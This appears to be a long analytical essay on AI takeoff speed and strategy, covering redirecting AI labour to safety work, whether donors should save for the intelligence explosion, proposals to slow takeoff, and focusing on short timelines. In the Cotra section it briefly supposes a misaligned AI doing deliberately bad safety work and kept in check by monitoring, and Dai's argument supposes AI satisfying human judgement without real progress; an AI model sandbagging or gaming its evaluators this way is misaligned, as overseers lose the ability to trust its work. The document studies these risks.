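Leaving problems to AI also requires someone to set AI to work on them. In an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra said that once AI has automated most AI research, companies should redirect as much AI labour as possible from building stronger AI to protecting society from it. AI could study alignment, find and repair security flaws in power grids and weapons systems, design defences against new diseases, and help hostile governments find agreements they could both accept. Cotra compared this to police using cars to catch criminals who have cars too.

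Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI more and more in their safety work. Her interviewer, Wiblin, pointed out that none of them had given a figure for how much of their AI labour they would redirect to it. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies redirect too little. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very able researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its competitors would be using theirs to get ahead. Companies could agree that each will redirect half of its computing power, but such a contract might break competition law. A legal requirement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need deep technical knowledge to judge what counts as safety research.

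The plan also needs a long enough window between the arrival of very useful AI and that of AI that nobody can control. Cotra thinks it could work if this window lasts at least six months to a year, but not if it lasts days or weeks. Once the window closes, the next systems could outpace the defences. The table shows how many researcher-years of protective work her imagined workforce of 100,000 would supply over windows of different lengths, if its size stayed constant.

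| Length of the window | 0.1% of AI labour redirected | 50% of AI labour redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4 | 1,900 |
| One year | 100 | 50,000 |
| Ten years | 1,000 | 500,000 |

A company that redirected half of its AI labour for two weeks would get 19 times as much protective work as one that redirected 0.1% for a year. Commitments to redirect labour therefore matter a great deal even if takeoff is fast. But as in the lead-time model, labour can't fully replace time, even in some purely cognitive work. Cotra gives the example of a theoretical problem that takes several successive insights. A hundred AI systems can look for the first insight together, but none can start on the second until the first is found. If some defence needed five such steps of two months each, a two-week window would be too short even with the whole workforce.

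The order in which AI gains its abilities could cause trouble even in a longer window. AI learns best where it gets quick, clear feedback, as in coding, so it may be much worse at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. Many non-alignment challenges call for those skills. Cotra hopes people could use AI that is good at AI research to fill these gaps, but this would also take up part of the window.

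Wiblin suggested that the plan suits other challenges better than alignment, since it seems odd to ask an untrustworthy AI to make itself trustworthy. Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned system that might later want to threaten people with a bioweapon would also have a reason to do bad work on biodefence. She thinks people could still get useful work from early systems by monitoring and restricting them, but checking everything closely would slow the work down. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prepare only for alignment and leave the rest to AI, because they need AI's help while they are still unsure whether it is aligned.

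Cotra also thinks people should start now on the work that AI will be least able to speed up. Her examples are stockpiling protective equipment and making the public familiar with the idea of a treaty to slow AI down, an idea that might take years to spread.

Foundations could also direct this labour. Cotra was a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. More than 80% of its grant money went on paying people, and she suggested that in a few years most of it might go on computing power for AI that does similar work. The foundation might then have to spend billions of dollars very quickly, although its proposals usually began with a junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval. It would also need companies to sell it their best AI at a price it could afford. To prepare for high prices, it could own AI chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia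 whose value would rise with the cost of computing power.

### Whether donors should save their money

If AI labour will soon be cheap and plentiful, donors might do more good by saving their money to buy it then. As *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* explains, the economist Philip Trammell originated the broader idea of patient philanthropy, in which donors invest now and give much later, perhaps after a century or more. MacAskill and his Forethought colleague Tom Davidson argued for a much shorter wait in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode from 30 July 2026. They argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion.

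MacAskill and Davidson think that a donor who expects transformative AI could plausibly multiply an investment by 10 to 100, because markets don't yet seem to expect it. Donors could then hire AI instead of people, which would remove the shortage of good staff that makes organisations hard to expand today. Prices would also change in strange ways as thinking became cheap, and anyone who adapted faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains for a while. A donor could pay for huge amounts of AI research on biodefence, information security, or neglected subjects such as population ethics. The two see a much weaker case for waiting if the donor is small.

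Carol N (2026) replied a week later in Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30–50% would be better.

A donor with $1 billion would give $50 million by then if they followed MacAskill, and $300–500 million if they followed Manifund. If the rest grew tenfold, the first approach would leave $9.5 billion and the second $5–7 billion, so each extra dollar given now would mean ten dollars less later.

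Such returns are far from certain. To grow tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2029, an investment would have to almost double every year. In the discussion of *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, one contributor thought annual returns of 50–100% reasonable, given the past results of some specialised funds. The contributor also roughly calculated that if AI and related industries grow from 3% of the world's capital today to most of it within about a decade, investors in them could gain around 30-fold. That is only about 40% a year, which would roughly triple the money by the end of 2029. One of Manifund's readers joked that anyone who could find such returns so easily should start a competitor to Jane Street, the trading firm. *Most donors get risk wrong* points out that chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in a single month, and that many donors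 hold all their wealth in one AI company.

Even if the investments succeed, other donors' money may grow just as fast. In Carol N's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other donors' money, also invested in AI, will have grown tenfold too. They will give $1 trillion a year instead of the $100 billion otherwise expected, so the donor will provide only 1% of the total. If a donation does good in proportion to its share of all funding, giving now is worth 50 times as much as waiting.

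The figure of $100 billion a year may be too high. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic wealth, and considers it plausible that they will spend about 10% of it, or $40 billion, each year. It stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. If we use $40 billion in Carol N's example, the patient donor would provide about 2.5% of the total, and giving now would still be worth 20 times as much.

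Cheap AI labour doesn't help the patient donor in this model, because every other donor can buy it at the same price. Saving is the better choice only if the patient donor spends more effectively than the others, or if the year of the explosion matters many times more than this one. MacAskill and Davidson give reasons to expect both. The bargains they describe would go to those who adapt fastest, and MacAskill thinks people's decisions during the explosion could affect the whole future. MacAskill and Davidson also acknowledge that new money could crowd out a patient donor's gifts, so the disagreement is largely about how much of the new money will go to the same causes, and how soon.

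Others had already argued for giving before the new money arrives. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) says that donations made in the next few months will probably achieve much more than those made in a few years. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will come slowly and unevenly, and says smaller donors should start neglected projects that the largest funders won't.

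The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's position. He argued that by the time the money has grown, people will already have died or lost control, or else things will be going well and there will be plenty of funding. This closely resembles the argument that other preparation is either pointless or unnecessary, but Mowshowitz uses it as a reason to act sooner. Carol N suggested that he and MacAskill disagree because they value different things. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, so he puts more weight on improving the future than on preventing extinction. The best ways to improve it may become clear only during the explosion.

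Carol N also objected to handing a foundation to an aligned AI. To Carol N, giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounded too much like letting it take over, and it would be better to spend the money while humans still have power. MacAskill and Davidson worried that donors' own values may drift while they wait, and suggested that donors could irrevocably transfer their money to an independent foundation with a binding constitution.

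The case for saving is weakest where money can't make up for lost time. Carol N argues that new organisations need years to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and gain a reputation. Funders also need practice, because they learn by looking back at which grants worked. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* similarly argued that better information will come, but that by then people will have much less time to start anything new.

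MacAskill shares part of this worry. He told Davidson that his whole argument might fail if doing philanthropy well at a large scale depends on learning from real events one after another, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. Suppose a foundation needs four year-long rounds of grants to become good at its work. It could start from nothing in an eight-year takeoff and have four years left, but in a one-year takeoff it would have to finish three rounds beforehand, however much money it had saved.

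MacAskill's position already allows for some of this. He thinks the best use of money now is often whatever lets a donor give more, faster and more effectively once the explosion begins. Carol N replied that much ordinary giving does this, because the organisations it funds today are the ones that could use far more money in a few years. If so, 5% seems too little. A commenter on the post, Denkenberger, listed slow physical projects, including pilot factories and trials of crops grown in simulated nuclear winter. He wants them well under way before AGI arrives, because he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher around then.

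## The case for responding as problems appear, and for slowing takeoff

Another reason to leave a problem alone for now is that other people may deal with it. In a slow takeoff, problems tend to appear first in weaker forms, which gives companies, governments and the public a reason to act. They would also have years of help from AI before they faced the hardest decisions. OpenAI's policy of releasing steadily stronger systems relies on problems appearing in weaker forms first, so that people can respond. Some people doubt that takeoff will be slow enough on its own and want governments to slow it down.

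### What others will do anyway

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a fast takeoff, the danger of AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the few people already worried about it have to do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems misbehave in similar ways before any system is dangerous, and the companies building them put many engineers on the problem. In that case, he argued, the people who worried early should try to predict what those engineers will neglect and work on that.

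Shlegeris came to think that any company would try the simple versions of some well-known alignment proposals, such as having existing AI systems help people judge the answers of newer ones, because it would already be using AI to answer its other questions. He had previously thought that only people preoccupied with alignment would use these methods. He now saw the early researchers' contribution as an idea of how far such methods could go.

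Shlegeris was writing only about alignment, and his argument applies better to some other challenges than to others. An AI system that ignores instructions is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix mild misalignment. They have much less reason to stop their own chief executive, or a government that is a large customer, from using obedient AI to gain power. Nor would they profit from discovering that their systems have welfare that limits how people may use them. A slow takeoff may therefore not bring many engineers to work on these challenges, so his advice to look for what others will neglect favours working on them early.

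### Gradual change and resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a widely discussed case for expecting gradual change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and people's adoption of those products. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, even if methods improve suddenly.

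Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines, reorganise work and change how they hired and trained people. Safety precautions add further delay where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because developers had to expand that practice cautiously on real roads.

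Narayanan and Kapoor put little trust in estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no comparable past events or precise models to base them on. They instead recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage, whatever form it takes. Their examples include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and support for a free press. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which followed in September 2025, added that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes.

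This work is also done early, but it builds a general ability to respond instead of solving particular problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reached a similar conclusion about challenges that nobody can foresee. People who disagree completely about takeoff speed could therefore agree on much of what to do now.

Slow diffusion gives less protection against deliberate misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt the technology. They estimate that restricting access to dangerous capabilities gives defenders a few months at most, and think defenders should be preparing for what comes after.

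Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the early internet. Malicious programs spread in new ways, and 15-year-olds could take leading shopping sites and search engines offline. Defenders eventually recovered by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and fixing software faster. Governments did not have to restrict access to computers. This is good evidence that people can respond to a new danger after it appears, but the damage was temporary because the shopping sites could reopen. An engineered pandemic would do far more lasting damage, so they want action on biology now, such as better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking of dangerous materials.

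Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. People on both sides of the debate about AI's dangers support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but the two had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government. Governments can therefore fail to address a visible problem even when the remedies are fairly uncontroversial.

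Their position depends on takeoff speed more than its name suggests. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, for example through AI improving itself. He doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling advanced AI transformative, but still argued that human and organisational change would set the pace. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that effects may be gradual only at first. If so, several calm years would be poor evidence that the next few will be calm, and a government reassured by them might stop preparing shortly before the effects speed up.

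### Problems that people want to solve

Forethought's 2026 note, by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that institutions cope better with a slow takeoff because they get more warning before solutions have to be in place and are more likely to have AI labour that people can control. MacAskill and Taylor think these advantages help most with challenges that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. They rank catastrophes such as pandemics and wars first, then concentration of power, then damage to public reasoning, and last the corruption of human values.

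They don't defend the order at length, but people's motives would explain it. Presidents, executives and voters can all die in a pandemic, so they all have a reason to prevent one. Concentration of power harms most people but benefits whoever gains the power, who can also use the extra time. Many politicians benefit from particular falsehoods, and the public disagrees about which claims are false. If people's values become corrupted, they may approve of the result and see no need to fix it. Digital minds are not in the ranking, but the same reasoning would put them near the bottom, because they can't vote and their owners profit from using them freely.

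A slow takeoff should therefore reduce the need for early work on pandemics more than the need for early work on values. Values still may not deserve more effort overall, because the ranking is based only on how much slowness helps, not on how bad each problem is or how much early work could achieve.

Assuming the United States gains a decisive lead, Taylor roughly estimates the risk of a coup there at about 22% if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 10% if that happens by 2035 and 7% by 2045. She attributes the fall partly to slower takeoff and partly to a world that is better prepared in general, so speed explains only some of the 15-point difference.

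### Where responding late goes wrong

People usually learn about a technology's dangers from its weaker versions. As Ord told 80,000 Hours in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), that is how they learned to manage cars and guns. If AI made five years of progress in one year, the moderate failures that would otherwise lead to regulation might not occur. This supports responding as problems appear if takeoff is slow and people notice the failures.

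Some of the worst harms may never produce such a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, if AI is a normal technology, inequality, the erosion of social trust, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding will matter much more than sudden catastrophes. All of these can get slightly worse every year without an accident that forces an inquiry. Officials could hand decisions to AI one department at a time without ever having to ask whether AI should run the government.

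Noticing a problem late also leaves less time to respond. The treaty in the lead-time model takes 3.3 years with AI help. If governments recognise the problem only five years into an eight-year takeoff, three years remain and the treaty comes too late. Completing even half a year of the negotiations beforehand would have allowed the treaty to be finished in time.

A longer takeoff also means longer exposure to what MacAskill and Taylor call "state risk", the danger that people face in each year they spend in a risky situation. Early AI might raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic before superintelligence provides the defences, and great powers may be most likely to fight in the years before one of them wins the AI race. If, for illustration, these dangers added up to a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, a one-year takeoff would carry a 0.5% risk and a ten-year takeoff a 4.9%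 risk. The slower takeoff would have to cut other risks of similar severity by more than 4.4 percentage points to be worth it.

Assuming people avoid both AI takeover and extreme concentration of power, MacAskill puts the chance of also avoiding other catastrophes over roughly the next century at 98.5% if AI research is automated by 2027, and at 95.5% if that takes until 2045. He attributes the lower figure to the longer dangerous period. These estimates compare timelines and don't isolate takeoff speed, and he and Taylor stress that they are rough. But they imply that the problems a slow takeoff helps with most are also the ones that extra years of exposure make worse.

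### How much extra time is worth

MacAskill nevertheless supports slowing the intelligence explosion, particularly by pausing when AI reaches about human level. He argues that fairly short delays bring much of the benefit. Suppose a software-driven explosion lasts N months, and that its length adds value according to

**V(N) = k × log₂ N**

where k is the value of each doubling. Going from six months to a year doubles N, and so does going from 10 years to 20. Each change adds k, but one requires six more months and the other 120. The table works this out for several extensions.

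| Length of the explosion | Value added | Months added | Value per added month |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 months to 1 year | 1.0k | 6 | 0.167k |
| From 1 year to 2 years | 1.0k | 12 | 0.083k |
| From 1 year to 10 years | 3.3k | 108 | 0.031k |
| From 10 years to 20 years | 1.0k | 120 | 0.008k |

MacAskill thinks the value of extra time levels off even faster than a logarithmic curve, so going from six months to a year is worth more than going from 10 years to 20. Most problem-solving has diminishing returns, and once a problem is solved, more time adds nothing. Even a short delay would also help people avoid being taken by surprise. He expects the shorter extension to be far easier to achieve, too.

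Contrary to what he suggests, the fact that a problem can be fully solved shows only that the curve must flatten eventually. There could still be a steep stretch anywhere before that. If nobody has prepared, the treaty that takes 3.3 years can't be finished in time whether the explosion lasts six months or a year, but lengthening the explosion from three years to four would leave enough time to finish it.

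The logarithm makes more sense as a description of uncertainty about how long a response will take. If a response is as likely to need between six months and a year as between 10 and 20 years, each doubling of the available time adds the same chance of finishing. The formula doesn't suit a response already known to take several years, but if enough of the work is done early, a short delay can still give such a response time to finish. With 2.5 years of the negotiations already complete, the treaty takes another 0.8 years, so it would be finished in time if the explosion lasted a year but not if it lasted six months.

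Wei Dai, who thinks some of these problems will probably need a pause of several decades, replied to MacAskill that people may have to solve several problems at once to get a very good future. In his example, the chance of solving any one problem starts at 50%, and the remaining chance of failure halves every ten units of time, which we can treat as years. For one problem, the first decade adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 12.5. If people must solve four such problems, the chance of solving all of them rises from 6% to 32% in the first decade and to 59% in the second, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

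Dai gave two further reasons to expect rising returns. A long pause could give people with enhanced intelligence time to grow up and speed the work. Humanity may also need to reach a certain level of understanding before it can make good decisions about AI, in which case the last bit of progress toward that level matters enormously.

The four-problem example depends heavily on how quickly the chance of failure falls. If it halved every six months because AI did most of the work, the chance of solving all four problems would be 32% after six months and 59% after a year. Extending the time from 10 years to 20 would then barely improve the chance of success. So MacAskill and Dai disagree largely about how fast people could solve these problems with AI's help. Dai is pessimistic because human judgement is the only way to check progress on such questions, and AI might learn to satisfy that judgement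 without making real progress. His objection is strongest for questions about values, where people may never discover that an answer is wrong, and weaker for problems such as securing a power grid, where defenders can test the result.

### Three ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a long slowdown, which it calls Plan A. Under this plan, the United States and China agree to ban rapid improvement of AI by AI, which delays superintelligence by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who worked on the plan, as saying that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

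Under the plan, companies would publish how they train their systems. This would make unsafe practices easier to spot and let others catch up, so that no company or country gained an overwhelming lead. Development would halt in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms the best human experts, and could stay there indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the deal broke down, the new race could start with 10 or 100 times as much computing power. The plan therefore lets each side destroy what the other has built since the deal. Each would place some new data centres in third countries, so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

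This would still be a very fast decade for institutions. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid work. At an ordinary growth rate of 3%, doubling takes about 23 years, so each year would bring about 23 years of ordinary economic growth, compared with ten if a century were compressed into a decade. Alignment researchers would have more time, but parliaments might still fall behind. Kokotajlo expects AI advisers to help people keep up to some extent, though he thinks life would be bewildering.

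Ord proposes a moratorium on superintelligence rather than a "pause", because a pause ends by default, while under a moratorium those who want to resume must first make a compelling case. He thinks nobody has yet shown that building superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has the right to impose its risks on everyone else. He hasn't settled what the limit should be. Governments could cap AI's capabilities, limit how much they may improve each year, or restrict the computing power that companies use for AI-driven AI research.

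In a note that Forethought published in January 2026, MacAskill proposed a much shorter pause. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month once AI crosses an agreed threshold. A panel of experts would use technical and economic measures to decide when that had happened. During the month, a convention would draft treaties on subjects such as new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

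The threshold should come late enough for AI to help with the drafting and for politicians to see what is coming, but early enough that no country is already dominant. By the logarithmic formula, one extra month adds about 0.22k in a six-month explosion and 0.02k in a five-year one, not counting whatever the convention achieves. MacAskill accepts that his plan suits takeoffs lasting from several months to a few years. The delegates might arrive too late if takeoff lasted days or weeks, and ordinary politics might be enough if it lasted much longer.

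| | Plan A | Moratorium | Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No rapid AI-driven AI research; later a halt at expert-level AI | No superintelligence | No frontier AI development |
| Duration | About a decade, longer if necessary | Until people make a compelling case for lifting it | One month, which delegates could extend |
| Main use of the time | Solving alignment and spreading AI's power widely | Establishing safety and public consent | Writing treaties on the other challenges |

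### Whether anyone would agree to slow down

Plan A put the chance of governments adopting something like it at 5–20%, but Kokotajlo had already changed that estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare. He told 80,000 Hours that even if governments adopted the plan, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The limits would be hard to negotiate. In the scenario, governments let the production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold each year, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a response to the scenario, expects agreeing on the limits to be the hardest part of the deal. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, and the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had.

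A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would connect AI with China in the way the plan needs. The reader argued that governments frightened enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies. This would undermine the plan's aim of spreading power and worsen one of the challenges other than alignment. People could also fail even if the monitoring worked. The plan's appendix on failures describes regulators who defer to companies, and officials who underestimate risks because they want to believe they have succeeded.

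Kapoor and Narayanan object to relying on restrictions at all. If society depends on keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands, one discovery that makes training cheaper could defeat the policy, and the damage would be greater if nobody had invested in other defences. Governments would also need ever more power over what people may build and publish. Plan A reduces one of their worries by letting several companies reach the same level, but still requires governments to supervise AI development for many years. Their criticism applies less to a one-month convention, which would end before such powers became routine unless the delegates kept extending it.

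Ord acknowledges that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, let computing power accumulate, or leave many companies just below the limit and ready to race when the moratorium ended. He thinks investors might instead stop betting on superintelligence, and the ban could become easier to maintain as people got used to it. He compares this to human cloning, which most researchers avoid because they think it is wrong, without anyone having to watch every laboratory. Governments could also limit the build-up of computing power by restricting the few companies that make essential chip-making equipment.

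MacAskill's convention would require little of countries, which is an advantage but could also make it fail. A country with a lead of only a few months might refuse to give up one of them, and rivals could use that month to steal its AI. After the convention, the leading country might be strong enough to ignore the treaties. A commenter worried that governments would neglect gradually growing dangers while waiting for an intelligence explosion that never came, or that AI would pass the chosen tests and trigger the convention too early.

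### What has to be ready first

Much of the work needed to slow takeoff has to be done before the slowdown begins. For Plan A, Kokotajlo wants engineers to start building and testing devices that verify what data centres are doing, along with tools that let inspectors audit them without exposing private data. He estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in data centres large enough for countries to declare, and that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Meanwhile, governments could track chips, protect whistleblowers, and require companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of for research. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which the organisation posted the day after releasing the scenario, says that much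 is still unknown about whether the plan is feasible or even desirable.

Ord uses a Cold War example to show how long it can take to find a solution. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers, and each needed proof that the other had done so. Someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and dragging the halves apart, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who dismiss verification of an AI agreement have thought about it for less than a day. Destroying expensive aircraft must also have seemed absurd at one time, and some methods have to wait until governments are willing to consider them.

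The convention would need the most preparation relative to its length. The American drug regulator's 15 days of public notice alone would take half the month. Before the month began, governments would have to agree on the threshold, appoint the panel, and know how to check that their rivals had stopped. MacAskill points out that when countries write new constitutions, drafters often do most of the work well before the convention meets. He hopes that a fixed future occasion would give research institutes a reason to start on the treaties now.

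## The case for concentrating on short timelines

Writing treaties and testing ways to verify them can take years, and powerful AI may arrive before anyone has finished. Some people therefore want most effort to go into work that would be useful even if powerful AI arrives very soon. Starting early isn't always enough, because a ten-year negotiation that began tomorrow would be of little use if governments had to make the decisive choices in 2029.

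### Why early scenarios may deserve extra effort

In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued for concentrating on short timelines in a reply to Ord, who had recommended planning for a wide range of dates. Greenblatt put the chance of AI fully automating AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought most people should focus on these scenarios because they are fairly likely and effort has more effect in them.

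Few people are working on the problems now, and many more will be if AI takes longer. A world that still looks much like today's is also easier to plan for. Greenblatt expects early scenarios to be more dangerous and thinks most efforts achieve more where the danger is greater, though he says this depends on his views about the risks. He also suspects that people reason better about events that are close and concrete. Ord favours a balanced portfolio, but he told Wiblin that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected.

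Greenblatt's probabilities are less settled than his arguments about leverage. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering (SWE), he reported nearly doubling his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%. He warned that further reflection could easily change it again. That revision alone made work that helps only in that scenario almost twice as valuable by his estimate.

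*What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) gives two more reasons to favour early scenarios. One is that they may contain most of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of AI automating AI research by 2029, and that AI takeover follows in 30% of those cases but in only 5% of the others. Early scenarios then contribute 7.5 percentage points of risk and later ones 3.75, so early scenarios account for two-thirds of the total risk.

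This argument works only if the overall risk is fairly low. A pessimist might put the risk of takeover at 95% in early scenarios and 80% in later ones. Early scenarios would then account for only 28% of the total risk, and later ones for 92% of the chance of avoiding takeover. Delaney accepts that such a pessimist may do better working on later scenarios, where success is at least possible.

Delaney's other reason is that people can switch from preparing for short timelines to preparing for long ones more easily than the reverse. Imagine 100 people who think the decisive choices are equally likely to come in five years or in ten. If they all prepare for the early date and it passes, they can spend the next five years on the later one, so each scenario gets 500 person-years of work. If they instead divide their time equally until the early date passes, the early scenario gets 250 person-years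 and the later one 750.

Switching doesn't help with work that has to happen in sequence, such as negotiating a treaty. Delaney makes the same exception for building an AI safety community, which can't be rushed at the end.

The other considerations on Delaney's list favour focusing on longer timelines. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence in ten years. A later US administration may be more willing to regulate AI. The best futures may be easier to reach if society has more time to prepare, although longer timelines make it more likely that an autocracy will lead AI development. Overall, Delaney finds the case for focusing on short timelines slightly stronger, and suggests that people focus on roughly the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Greenblatt's figures, that would be early 2029,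 about two years before his median.

### Weighting decisions by importance and leverage

Levin (2026) argues in *Timelines to what?*, published on Coefficient Giving's blog, that people should ask when the most important decisions will be made, and then give more weight to periods when their work has more leverage. Forecasting when AI will reach a given capability threshold isn't enough to determine when those decisions will be made, because some come before the threshold and others come long after.

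Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but he agreed with Levin that about 40% of the importance lies in decisions made after 2036. Levin then assumed that, compared with work done from 2029 to 2036, earlier work has three times the leverage and later work has a third. Multiplying each share of importance by its leverage gives 45, 25, 20 and 13.3. Dividing these by their total, 103.3, gives the weighted shares in the table, which also shows results for milder multipliers.

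| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multipliers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **Weighted share** | **44%** | **24%** | **19%** | **13%** |
| Milder multipliers | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Weighted share** | **24%** | **27%** | **21%** | **28%** |

The result depends heavily on the multipliers, and Levin had little evidence for them. He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in Coefficient Giving's 2024 staff survey, and he says they may be completely wrong. With the milder multipliers, the share for the years before 2029 falls by almost half, and the period after 2036 becomes the most important.

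Levin applies his method to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference after that. If the student assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, getting the degree and skipping it have equal value, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equal seven years without the degree.

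Weighting the years by importance favours the degree. A student who skips it can influence decisions worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points. A student who takes it misses the first 15 points but has 1.4 times the impact on the other 45, for a total of 63. Applying Levin's threefold multiplier to the first 15 points raises the value of going straight to work to 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 points. The degree would then have to double the student's yearly impact to break even.

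Even with a multiplier of 1.5, going straight to work is slightly better, at 67.5 points to 63, and the two options are equal at 1.2. The multiplier for the period after 2036 doesn't affect the comparison, because the degree no longer matters by then. But the calculation assumes that the student would miss everything important that happens before 2029. If a third of that had happened before the course began, the break-even multiplier would rise to 1.8.

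A more serious limitation is that Levin credits work to the period in which people make the decisions, although the work may have to come much earlier. If governments will decide in 2035 how to divide space resources, and the negotiations take seven years, diplomats have to begin in 2028. The value assigned to work in 2028 should therefore include the importance of that decision, even though the decision belongs to a long-timeline scenario. Levin's weights may therefore understate how much people should do now to prepare for later decisions on challenges with long lead times.

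Levin would still be wary of research aimed at those decisions, because it faces more competition later and researchers have to guess what the world will look like. A degree is more flexible because it is useful in many different futures.

### Older estimates of the discount

Attempts to calculate the advantage of early scenarios go back at least to Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that work has logarithmic returns, so an extra hour is worth less when many other people will also contribute. This gives:

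**Value of early-scenario work ÷ value of later-scenario work = ratio of probabilities × ratio of relevance × ratio of total effort**

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. The median estimates were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to later AI, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra hour on the unlikely early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

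However, the researchers' five estimates of the difference in total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, that range would make early-scenario work from about half to ten times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt's second model gave the opposite result. It assumes that work done now attracts more people, who attract still more, so a 1% increase in the total work on a problem persists as the field grows. Under this assumption, work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the truth lay between the two models. People who recruit and train others should therefore discount later scenarios less than people who solve problems directly do.

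In 2015, the main reason not to focus on early AI was its low probability. For someone who shares Greenblatt's forecast, the probabilities now favor focusing on it, since even odds by 2031 would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to at least 1.

A later version of the argument expressed the advantage as a discount per decade. It appeared in comments on a September 2022 follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, a post about choosing academia over industry. One commenter calculated that if the community kept growing at its current pace, a scenario with 20-year timelines might receive almost 1,000 times as much work as one with five-year timelines. The commenter settled on a twentyfold penalty per decade for this extra competition, then halved it because problems become more tractable with time, to get a tenfold discount. Another commenter guessed three- to fivefold but didn't think tenfold was crazy.

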